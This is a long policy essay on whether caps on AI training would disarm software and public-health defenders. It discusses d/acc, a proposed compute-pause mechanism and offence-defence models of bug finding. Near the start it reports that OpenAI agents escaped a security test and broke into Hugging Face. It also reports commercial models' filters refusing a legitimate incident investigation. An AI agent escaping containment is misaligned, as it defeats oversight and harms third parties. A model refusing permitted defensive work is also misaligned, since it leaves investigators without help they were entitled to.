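# Defensive AI and the claim that restraint disarms defenders

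## What the claim says and what a cap would restrict

Attackers and defenders in computer security increasingly use the same artificial intelligence. A model that can find flaws in a program is useful both to the company that wrote the program and to a thief. In public health, the biological knowledge that helps researchers design a treatment can help someone else design a pathogen. A law that limits AI will therefore limit some protective work as well as dangerous work, and writers on AI policy disagree about how much that loss matters.

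The strictest such laws would be binding caps, or legally enforced limits on AI development or use. Drafters usually set a cap by the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers). Calls for slower development grew in the summer of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to pause, and AI workers petitioned the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Critics often object that a cap would take tools from the people who defend software and public health, while attackers carried on.

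### Who makes the claim, and against what

Brian Williamson, a partner at the London consultancy Communications Chambers whose clients have included technology companies, made the claim in August 2026 in the online journal of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis. His article starts from an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use a model to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator pasting in attack commands from an attacker. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model,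 so nobody can later withdraw access. The team ran it on the company's own machines and did in hours what would usually take days.

Williamson concluded that governments should avoid "misguided restrictions that tie the hands of defenders". He reasoned that sophisticated attackers will eventually get capable models and ignore the rules, so the question for policy is whether defenders can get them too. He objected to hasty legislation in Brussels, Washington's limits on access to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available) and protectionism against Chinese open models. He did not discuss a cap on training. Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting open models, drew a narrower lesson from its own emergency, which was that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own hardware. It added that the episode was "not an argument against safety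 measures on hosted models".

Joshua Saxe made a fuller version of the argument. He was formerly the AI security tech lead at Meta, and his current role as a co-founder of the AI security firm Abundant Security gives him a commercial stake in defenders' access to good models. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued that defenders start with real advantages because they outnumber attackers, own far more of the processors that run AI, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. He also argued that attackers can manage without the closed models of American companies, because open-weight models are only a few months behind and users can strip out their safety training. In an earlier post, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he wrote that closed models had always exposed attackers to surveillance,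 since the provider logs what its customers do, and that a good open-weight model frees them from it. On this account, restricting closed models mostly hurts defenders.

Saxe too was writing about access and release. He is much more open to a pause in development than his title might suggest. When the host of ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now* asked him about one, he said a pause "sounds great" if all the Chinese and American labs would join, but that he did not think they would.

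Some people apply the claim to development itself. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, he argued, so defenders need the strongest models to stay ahead. Sanders had also cited the AI-aided synthesis of new viruses as a danger. Londoño replied that those viruses overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural virus, and that a pause would end such breakthroughs.

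Londoño's worry, unlike Williamson's, is that defenders would lose their lead time, the period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. If a pause held everyone at the same level, attackers would catch up with defenders and then stop. That would hurt defenders, but less than standing still while attackers moved ahead.

The opposite argument also uses lead time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to harden itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said at a conference that CyberScoop covered in September that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure". Cairncross was referring to keeping the technology from adversaries, which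 is a different policy from a cap. Still, both officials and executives can think that defenders lack time more than they lack better models. Whether they are right is a question of fact, and much of the dispute over caps depends on the answer.

### Four premises

For the claim to count against a particular cap, four things have to be true:

1. Attackers would keep or gain capability under the cap.
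2. Defence needs models stronger than the cap allows.
3. No workable exemption would preserve those models for defenders.
4. Defenders turn the capability they have into actual protection.

The claim that a cap disarms defenders fails in any of four cases. If attackers lose as much capability as defenders do, the cap gives attackers no advantage. If the permitted models are good enough for defence, the cap takes away nothing that defenders need. If the law can let defenders keep stronger models, it can limit AI without disarming them. And if known flaws stay unfixed because defenders lack staff or money, a better model would not have fixed them, so defenders lose little without one.

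Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should give the claim only about 41%. But they are not independent, and the premises about attackers and about defenders' needs make each other less likely. In June 2026 Saxe told Reuters, in a story that the Miami Herald carried, that Anthropic's Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but "an incremental advance over other models that are already open". If he is right, attackers already have most of what Mythos offers, and defenders who lose Mythos can fall back on most of it too. Both premises can then be true only if the small remaining gap matters a great deal to defence. It might, because a slightly better model may find a flaw a few weeks earlier, and in security it matters who finds the flaw first, but showing this would take evidence.

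The premise about exemptions depends partly on who counts as a defender. In *The definition of cyber "defense"*, Rohlf (2025) objected that policymakers tend to picture the people who watch live systems for break-ins and forget the engineers who write the software and remove its flaws before anyone runs it. An exemption for incident responders alone would leave most of those engineers without the model.

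Even enthusiasts for AI defence have doubts about whether capability will turn into protection. Rohlf's *AI + Cyber and the Security Dilemma* (2024) argues that AI should help defenders more than attackers, but concedes that the best defences are useless where nobody adopts them. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) relays an argument from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers face technical problems, which AI is good at solving, while defenders also have to get a budget approved, find a time to take the server down, and settle who is to blame if something breaks. Heaton works for a consultancy that sells technology advice, but these obstacles are familiar. In the ChinaTalk interview, Saxe said that a regional hospital network may have one IT person and another who has picked up some security skills.

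### From vulnerability to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone make software do what it should not. Suppose a server lets users test their connection by sending a short message, which the server sends back. The user also states how long the message is:

```c
void echo(const char *msg, size_t actual, size_t claimed) {
    send_bytes(msg, claimed);
}
```

The function never compares the claimed length with the actual one, and that omission is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of it. Here an attacker sends four letters and claims to have sent 5,000. The server returns the four letters and then the next 4,996 bytes of its own memory, which may include passwords. Heartbleed, a famous flaw of 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, worked in much this way. A patch is a change that removes the vulnerability, in this case one line before the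 call to `send_bytes`:

```c
    if (claimed > actual) return;
```

While the maintainers don't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and they have no patch for it. Once they publish a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so a machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch may be less safe than it was before the patch came out.

Defenders had automatic ways of finding such flaws long before language models. In fuzzing, a program feeds another program many generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. A fuzzer would find the flaw above quickly if a memory checker was running to detect the stray read, since a large share of random length pairs would trigger it. Fuzzing does worse when a flaw lies behind a condition that random input rarely meets. If the server first checked for one particular four-byte code, a blind guess would pass about once in 4.3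 billion tries. Good fuzzers improve on those odds by tracking which inputs reach new parts of the program and varying those. A language model can instead read the code, work out what the check requires and write an input that passes it. Whether a cap would hurt defenders depends partly on how strong a model must be to do this well.

Once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, tell the maintainers, write a patch that breaks nothing else, and get it onto every affected machine. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* says the industry is used to taking these steps in sequence over weeks and months, and argues that frontier models have sped up discovery while fixes lag behind.

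### Three classes of system

People call all the tools in this debate "AI", but a cap on training compute would affect them very differently. A narrow system is trained for a single domain or task, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 models, which screen text for attempts to manipulate a language model. Nikolaidis, an engineer who worked on such tools at Meta, lists two sizes, the larger with 86 million parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Even with a trillion tokens, training the larger model would take about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The EU's AI Act begins its extra duties for the largest general models at 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twenty thousand times as much. A training cap anywhere near that level would not restrict such a classifier.

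A general model that does a narrow job is easy to mistake for a narrow system. Hugging Face first noticed its intruder because a language model sorts its security alerts to separate real signals from the daily noise. That job is narrow, but the model was trained on text of every kind. Whether a cap would affect it depends on how much computation went into training it, however small the job is.

Most caps are meant for frontier models such as Mythos. A cap on these models could weaken any defence that needs one. Whether a cap would have hindered a given defensive success therefore depends on which model was used and whether an older or smaller one would have worked.

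### Kinds of cap

The word "cap" covers several policies, and a defender would lose something different under each.

| Kind of limit | What the law does | What a defender would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stops new, stronger models and leaves existing ones in use | Future improvements, but none of today's tools |
| Rollback | Also withdraws models already in use | Tools that the defender relies on now |
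| Access restriction | Decides who may use a model, as distinct from whether anyone may build it | The model, if the defender is outside the permitted group |
| Limit on total computing power | Restricts the chips or data centres that can run or train AI | Volume: less code checked and fewer alerts read |

A freeze is less strict than it sounds if the law sets it by training computation, because developers keep learning to get more out of the same number of FLOP, and engineers keep improving the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, directs its search and checks its output. Both defenders and attackers would keep gaining under such a freeze. The Hugging Face case, which Williamson offers as a warning against restrictions, is a weak argument against a freeze because the model that helped had already been released, so the team could still have used it.

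The same case is a good argument against a rollback. A law-abiding company would have to delete GLM-5.2, while criminals kept their copies. Saxe estimates that eight high-end processors in a warehouse are enough to run it, and inspectors would have trouble finding every such warehouse.

In practice, an access restriction can also have the effect of a rollback. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny two models to foreign nationals, and that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

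People who make the claim should pay more attention to a limit on total computing power. Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder and a champion of defensive technology, has said he would consider a temporary one. Yet it would reduce an advantage that Saxe counts on, defenders' larger stock of processors. The Center for a New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) makes the old point that defenders must secure a vast area while an attacker has to succeed only once. Defenders therefore need more computation, and a small gang with a few processors might not be affected by the limit at all. Much would depend on whether the law counted only the computation used to train models or also that used to run them.

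### One country or all of them

Where the cap applies matters as much as what it limits. Sanders has introduced a bill for a moratorium on US data centres. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, objects in *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American* that it would do nothing to stop AI development abroad. That is hard to dispute. If one country imposed a cap, foreign laboratories would keep training stronger models, and attackers would get some of them. Defenders in the capped country might also download foreign open-weight models, as Hugging Face did, if their law allowed it. They would then depend on foreign suppliers, which alarms Saxe, who does not want Chinese models running commands on American servers.

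Supporters of a pause often accept this reasoning. Fudan University summarises a proposal for leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with verification, because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer.

A global cap would limit attackers too, because a much stronger model can't be leaked or copied if no laboratory trains it. Attackers would be left with today's models, whatever they could add by fine-tuning and better scaffolds, and whatever a government trained in secret. One Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and tells governments to prepare for a Mythos-level model on every desk. That may be true of models that already exist, but a cap would apply to much stronger models that nobody has trained yet.

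Saxe replies that such a cap would require more cooperation between the United States and China than the two have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. That is a serious reason to doubt that a global cap will come about or hold, but it leaves open how defenders would fare under a cap that held.

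## Defensive acceleration (d/acc) and its view of a compute pause

Support for better defensive tools can be compatible with support for limits on AI. Vitalik Buterin wants to speed up the development of such tools and, in an emergency, to limit AI. He set out the case for speeding up defensive tools in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten. The name plays on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", whose followers want technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Buterin agrees with them that delay does great harm, but he makes an exception for AI because a machine more intelligent than people could kill everyone or help a small group rule everyone else. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with catastrophic risks, he put the chance of a terrible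 outcome from AI at 8 or 9%.

### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. Buterin starts with defence because he thinks free government partly depends on it. People who can easily protect themselves have less need for a powerful authority to do it. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country with a weak central government survive among stronger neighbours. Terrain may not explain that much of Swiss history, but the mechanism is easier to believe on a small scale. If computers were hard to break into, governments would have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch a few hackers.

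He sorts physical defences by the size of the threat, from wars down to viruses, and digital ones by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone recognises password theft as an attack, but people disagree about what counts as misinformation.

| Kind of defence | Some of Buterin's examples | AI it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | Satellite internet, village solar power | Little or none |
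| Biological | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, open-source vaccines, early detection of outbreaks | Little for filters and lamps, some for detection |
| Cyber | Security chips in phones, browsers that isolate each program, automatic bug finders | None for the first two, perhaps a frontier model for the third |
| Information | Community Notes, prediction markets | A small statistical model |

Most of this would survive any cap on training. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is a good example of how little AI such a tool can need. Users attach notes to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. A simple count would favour whichever political camp had more voters, so the system fits a model to all the ratings at once. In the terms that Buterin used with 80,000 Hours, it is roughly this:

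rating ≈ friendliness of user + helpfulness of note + (polarity of user × polarity of note)

The product at the end accounts for the support that a note gets from its own side, and the system publishes notes that still score well on helpfulness. The model uses two numbers for each user and two for each note, so a million users and a million notes would require four million numbers, about a twentieth of the parameters in the larger Meta classifier described above.

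Automatic bug finding is different because it may improve with every stronger model. Buterin expects it to favour defenders eventually. If developers and attackers all had a free program that finds every flaw, developers would run it on each change before release, and attackers would then find nothing. This works for new code that somebody maintains, but it does much less for a hospital's ten-year-old scanner. In the meantime, an attacker may well run the tool on old code before the owner does. Defenders would also need a very good bug finder, which a compute cap might stop anyone from training.

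Buterin has a stake in some of the defences he supports. His list includes blockchains and cryptographic proofs of identity, and the Ethereum network he co-founded provides this kind of technology. Balvi, which funds some of the biological projects he praises, got its money from his windfall in a joke cryptocurrency.

### The older idea and what Buterin added

The principle behind d/acc is about twenty years older than the name. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. The order matters because a defence does the most good if it is in use before many groups can build the weapon. In a 2022 paper that Buterin recommends, Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea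 into a principle for governments and others who shape research. They counted three kinds of technology as reducing risk: those that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend against it, and substitutes that do the same job with less danger, as solar power can for coal.

Restraint was thus part of the idea from the start, but Buterin added a concern about who exercises it. Bostrom had counted technologies that help attack and defence equally as an advantage if responsible countries developed them. Buterin does not trust anyone to pick those countries. He wrote that enthusiasm for American weapons means betting on the country's future morals as well as its present ones. He also saw "far too many plans to save the world" that gave a few people extreme and opaque power.

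This made him more open to a ban than his praise of technology would suggest. In nine polls on social media, he asked whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. A majority chose delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the nine. He then wondered whether agreements to ban extremely advanced AI outright, perhaps with exceptions for biomedical AI, might be more popular than licensing. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) pointed out a selection effect in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*: Buterin's followers tend to like alternatives to state-run currency, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising. The polls are therefore weak evidence of what the general public thinks, though they do show that a group that mostly likes technology preferred to delay advanced AI.

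### Liability first, then a pause button

Readers who feared AI told Buterin that his programme suited a world with fifty years to prepare. They said that if general AI was three years away and superintelligence another three, someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology. He replied in January 2025 with "d/acc: one year later", which the news site ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik's new article* (2025). In it, he asked which limits he would support if the risk was very high and timelines were as short as five years.

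Buterin was wary of the proposed rules. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put safety duties on developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model. Training cost soon looked like a fragile basis for regulation, because the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its v3 model for about $6 million, and models such as OpenAI's o1 shifted much of the cost from training to use. Buterin also expected governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligent AI.

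Buterin's first choice is liability. Courts would make the users of an AI system pay for the harm they do with it, and would turn to the companies that offer or build the system where users can't pay. He would also hold liable the owners and operators of equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe, a group legislators had mostly overlooked. A factory would then have a reason to patch its controllers, because leaving them unpatched could make it liable for a share of the damages. This kind of liability would not take any model away from defenders, and it might produce more protection than a new tool would, provided that the owners can respond. A regional hospital with one IT person would face the same risk without enough staff to reduce it.

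If liability proved too weak, he would want a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, with the aim of being able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Governments could start by registering AI chips and verifying where they are. In the more ambitious version, manufacturers would build a secure chip into every industrial AI processor, which would run only if it received signatures each week from three major international institutions, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would not name a device, so the institutions could not keep one processor running without keeping all of them running. If any of the three refused to sign, every such processor would stop within about a week. The target is below 100% because consumer hardware would keep running.

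The design responds to a fear Buterin had described to 80,000 Hours. He said that stopping something as profitable as AI would take an institution close to a global government, and that people would try to seize it for other ends. All-or-nothing signatures would prevent officials from favouring friends or punishing enemies. For similar reasons, Buterin rejects former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to win the AI race and then make China accept limits, and would rather limit everyone equally.

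Vitalik Buterin regards the pause as a stopgap. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do now, so people must use the pause to build defences. He also thinks a year of work with wartime urgency could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The figure is rhetorical, though researchers did develop Covid vaccines in under a year.

Buterin, who originated d/acc, sees it as compatible with a cap on computing power, but he wants the means of imposing one to be ready first. When Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin answered that policymakers and engineers should build the means to cut computing power later instead of slowing AI now, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*.

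### What the pause would take from defenders

Buterin's essay does not work out what would happen to defences that run on AI. These defences would do worse than under a freeze, because a soft pause would stop the processors that existing models run on. Hugging Face's team could not have traced its intruder on stopped processors. No one could have exempted the team either, because the feature that prevents exemptions for armies also prevents them for incident responders.

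Attackers would lose rented processors and hosted models too. But processors sold before the scheme began would contain no secure chip, and a criminal with eight of them could carry on while law-abiding owners switched theirs off as ordered. This problem would shrink over time. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year, the old processors would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three, so the signatures alone could not deliver a 90% cut until the fourth year. Anyone who prefers the option of a pause later to a cap now therefore has to start building the mechanism very early.

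Whether defenders should accept the loss depends on what prompts the pause. Buterin has in mind an AI close to superintelligence that starts doing things that could lead to catastrophe. A year or two of slower log analysis is a small loss compared with that risk, though it would be a large one if pauses were routine policy.

Such a scheme may never be enforceable. Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive without military enforcement, which the critic said will not happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That comparison is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the major powers to install the chips.

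### Sorting defence from offence

Nielsen expects it to be surprisingly hard to decide which technologies d/acc should accelerate. Many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive. He noted that a technology can't be classed as offensive just because a group can kill people with it, since a group can also kill people by withholding a vaccine. Buterin had compared defence with freedom, an idea people keep using although they argue about its boundaries. The comparison works well for air filters, which are hard to use against anyone, but badly for AI, where bug finders are a central example and are hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

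A loose label is also easy to abuse. The programme for *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), a talk at an Ethereum conference, lists longevity and decentralized AI alongside biological defence. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change perhaps 10% of their behaviour and describe the rest as serving his vision. An AI company could similarly describe a general model as defensive. If a cap exempted defensive work, a regulator would have to decide which work qualified. The soft pause would not require anyone to know what a processor was for.

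### Whether defence can keep up

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put to Buterin an argument by Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on cryptography, that AI will speed up research of every kind and that one line of research favouring attackers could be enough for disaster. If AI opened fifty new fields, each with an independent 2% chance of producing a weapon that nobody can defend against, the chance of at least one such weapon would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

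Buterin replied that strong defence in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, yet he finds it unclear whether warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. If he is right, the fifty chances are lower than they look, since clean indoor air would reduce the spread of many different engineered viruses at once. But such general defences may have to be very strong. In his worst case, each infected person infects 18 others, and filtering the air cuts that to nine or perhaps fewer. At nine, masks, vaccines and isolation would have to prevent more than eight-ninths of the remaining infections for the epidemic to shrink.

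Buterin's optimism is better supported in software. Wiblin observed that people can rewrite a flawed program almost immediately but can't rewrite the human body. Secure software would also help against a hostile AI by preventing disasters that begin with the AI hacking into systems. Buterin did not claim that this would be sufficient, and said he was open to slowing particular sectors if it became clear that defence alone would not be enough.

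Nielsen worries about what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and would be trivial to make if people knew how. Building defences faster would not help, because the only protection would be for nobody to find out. He does not know whether such recipes exist. If they do, he thinks d/acc is a good start but does not address the central long-run problem. A two-year pause would not address it either. Anyone who takes this worry seriously should want longer and stricter limits than Buterin has proposed.

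### General progress as a form of defence

Accelerationists can reply that better AI of every kind is the quickest route to better defences. A model that reasoned well about biology and code would speed up most of the items in Buterin's table, and no committee could choose the right narrow projects in advance. Buterin accepts much of this. In 2023 he wrote that slowing even one sector is risky because the sectors are so interconnected, and his 2025 essay counts AI among the tools for building defences faster. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Guillaume Verdon, the best-known advocate of e/acc, debated whether AI progress can or should be steered. Verdon and a16z both stand to gain from rapid progress, since Verdon runs Extropic, which designs AI hardware, and a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

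The accelerationist reply is strongest for bug finding, where coding skill and defensive skill are nearly the same. Even there, the same progress helps attackers, so defenders gain only if they use it better or faster. Formal models of attack and defence are attempts to specify this condition.

For public health the reply is much weaker. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that everyone agrees in theory on cleaning indoor air but hardly anyone does it. A stronger model would not get air filters installed. He thought many neglected measures of this sort would need at most $5 billion of government money. Nielsen traces the neglect to incentives, because safety is a public good and its suppliers are seldom paid what it is worth. He wrote that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made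 ten times the profit.

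## Models of attack and defence under a cap

When attackers and defenders both get better AI, the contest between them resembles one in which both sides spend more money. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out who gains in that situation. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend, and they saw no reason to expect it to stay the same as spending grows. Writers on war had often treated it as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million should beat $2 million. But a country that can only afford to wall off half its border gets little from the wall, because an invader will go round it. If both countries double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has a much harder job.

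### Why more effort can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the same idea to zero-days. Suppose a system contains N flaws. An attacker's effort turns up A of them and a defender's effort turns up D, both at random, and the defender patches every flaw that turns up. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defender missed:

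zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days the attacker holds | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

At first, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so extra effort on both sides gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, leaving few for the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

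If the model is right, the effect of a cap depends on where it stops progress. A cap that held both sides at two flaws each would leave the attacker with 1.6 zero-days. Further progress would make things worse for the defender until both sides found five flaws, which would be the worst place for a cap. The defender would be better off than at two only after both sides had passed eight. Two people who accept the model can therefore disagree about a cap if one thinks current AI is near the start of the curve and the other thinks it is past the middle.

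Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-run effect of automated bug finding ambiguous. More powerful tools amount to more effort on both sides, which helps attackers at first. But automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do, which helps defenders because they patch any flaw that both sides find. In the extreme case, both sides run the same AI system, it finds the same five flaws for each, and the attacker holds no zero-days. The outcome then depends on who ran it first. The formula can't capture that because it describes a single round with no passage of time. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws.

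In some contests, growth on both sides always favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is a warship under missile attack. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time, then on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and twenty get through when a hundred face a hundred. The attacker keeps gaining because extra interceptors never close off every path to the ship. Software would behave the same way if its flaws never ran out.

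### Sparse or dense flaws

The security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Dan Geer, another security specialist, restated the question on the mailing list Dailydave, writing that removing one flaw from six takes away about a sixth of an attacker's options, but removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them. Schneier considered them plentiful but unevenly spread, according to *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023), which also cites two specialists who think they are dense in medical devices. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) proposed a compromise, that well-studied projects such as OpenSSL and Chrome have few enough flaws for patching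 to help, but there is an enormous amount of other code and people keep writing more.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that finding and patching flaws did much good. His data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a program at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested whether the rate was constant for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each flaw through old versions of the source code to find when it first appeared, which Rescorla's database did not reliably record. They then counted reports of flaws that had been in the code since the study's starting point in 1998.

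Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study to 28 in the second. One statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of these flaws by the end, which would leave about 40 out of roughly 130. Progress was slow, with a median flaw lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Reports might also have fallen because people stopped looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how much effort went into the search.

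OpenBSD was a favourable case, but the result has held up. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although newer code was not necessarily safer than old code. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD. So flaws in well-maintained software do seem to become fewer over time, or at least those that people can find with the methods available at the time. A more capable AI system may find flaws that nobody had counted.

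Researchers can also estimate the density of flaws from how often two parties find the same one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), used data on about 200 exploits from a company that develops them. Outsiders typically found and disclosed 0.9% of the flaws behind such a stockpile within 90 days, and 5.7% within a year. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. Ablon and Bogart noted that two searchers may rarely find the same flaw because flaws are dense, or because each one is very hard to find.

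The security writer Hanno Böck thought the data was too weak to support any conclusion. RAND did not name the company, which had an interest in the result. RAND also had no data on what the company's adversaries held, so it used overlap with public discoveries instead. Herr, Schneier and Morris examined public reports in *Taking Stock* (2017) and found more rediscovery, at 12.7% overall and 21.9% for Android.

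In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders find the same share of the flaws an attacker has found as they do of all flaws. An overlap of 6% or even 13% would therefore put defenders near the start of the curve, where growth on both sides favours attackers. This is a rough reading, because exploit developers and public researchers often use different methods and so find the same flaws less often than random searchers would. It also describes the years before language models could find bugs. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who co-wrote a review of Mythos's hacking abilities with the research group Epoch AI, expects AI to replace sparse sampling of code with dense sampling, which would eventually favour defence. But Chauvin also predicts a bumpy 2026 and 2027, because patches reach users slowly.

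### Lead time in a worked example

A simple example can include the timing that Garfinkel and Dafoe left out. All its numbers are invented. On day 0, a laboratory gives defenders a new AI model that makes 1,000 flaws findable. Defenders patch half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. Attackers get an equally good model on day 180, by which time defenders have halved the number three times:

1,000 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 125 flaws still open

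The result depends on both the length of the lead and the time defenders need to patch half the flaws. With a lead of only 60 days, 500 flaws would remain. The same number would remain after 180 days if defenders needed that long to patch half. Patching may be faster for some flaws. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes Anthropic as saying that serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to patch on average, though some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports. A lead of 180 days fits Saxe's estimate that open-weight models are a few months behind.

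Now suppose that, without a cap, laboratories release a stronger model every 120 days. Each one exposes another 1,000 flaws and reaches attackers 180 days after its release. The table gives the number of unpatched flaws that attackers could find on three dates.

| Policy after the first model | Day 180 | Day 300 | Day 420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global freeze | 125 | 31 | 8 |
| No cap | 125 | 156 | 164 |
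| Cap in the defenders' country only | 125 | 1,031 | 2,008 |
| No cap, with five patches a day | 100 | 500 | 900 |

Under the global freeze, attackers catch up with defenders, as Londoño feared, but by then defenders have patched seven-eighths of the flaws, and the number left keeps falling. If the freeze had come just before the first model, neither side could have found any of the 1,000 flaws.

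The freeze works in this example because it stops attackers too. If a government or a gang secretly trained the next model, it would find 1,000 flaws that no defender could. Better scaffolds would weaken the result less. Both sides would keep finding new flaws with the old model, so the freeze would only slow down what would happen without a cap. New code would have a similar effect if it contained flaws that the existing model could find.

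With no cap, the number of open flaws peaks after each model reaches attackers, and these peaks level off at about 167. Defenders never finish, because the example assumes that flaws are dense and that every new model exposes as many as the last. If flaws were sparse and each model exposed half as many as the one before, the number would fall to 94 by day 300 and 55 by day 420, which is still more than under the freeze. But defenders would have removed many flaws that a freeze leaves hidden in the code, so someone who later broke the rules would find fewer.

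The comparison also leaves out most of what a stronger model can do for defenders. It might write patches in addition to finding flaws. If each new model halved the time defenders need to patch half of the remaining flaws, only 5 flaws would be open on day 300 without a cap, compared with 31 under the freeze. Londoño's argument for continued progress is right if patching improves as fast as discovery.

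The cap in one country gives the worst result because foreign laboratories keep releasing models on schedule while defenders in that country get no new ones. Attackers then reach each new batch of flaws before anyone has patched any of it. This applies mainly to software that only companies in the capped country maintain. Much software is international, and if foreign defenders use the new models to fix a shared operating system, defenders in the capped country can install the patches and be almost as well off as with no cap. The result would also be milder if that country's laboratories had been the leaders, since the next model might then arrive later everywhere.

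If defenders could download the foreign model on the same day as attackers, they would start with all 1,000 flaws open instead of 125. They would still halve that number every 60 days, so their total exposure from each batch would be eight times what it is with a 180-day lead. They would still be far better off than in the table, where they never get the model.

In the last row, defenders have a fixed staff who can patch five flaws a day and always fix the oldest first. With a single model this limit hardly matters, since they finish 900 patches in 180 days. But three models a year expose about 3,000 flaws, and the staff can fix only about 1,800 in that time, so the backlog grows with every release. For these defenders, a freeze would bring the number of unpatched flaws down to zero by day 200, while a better bug finder would only add to the backlog.

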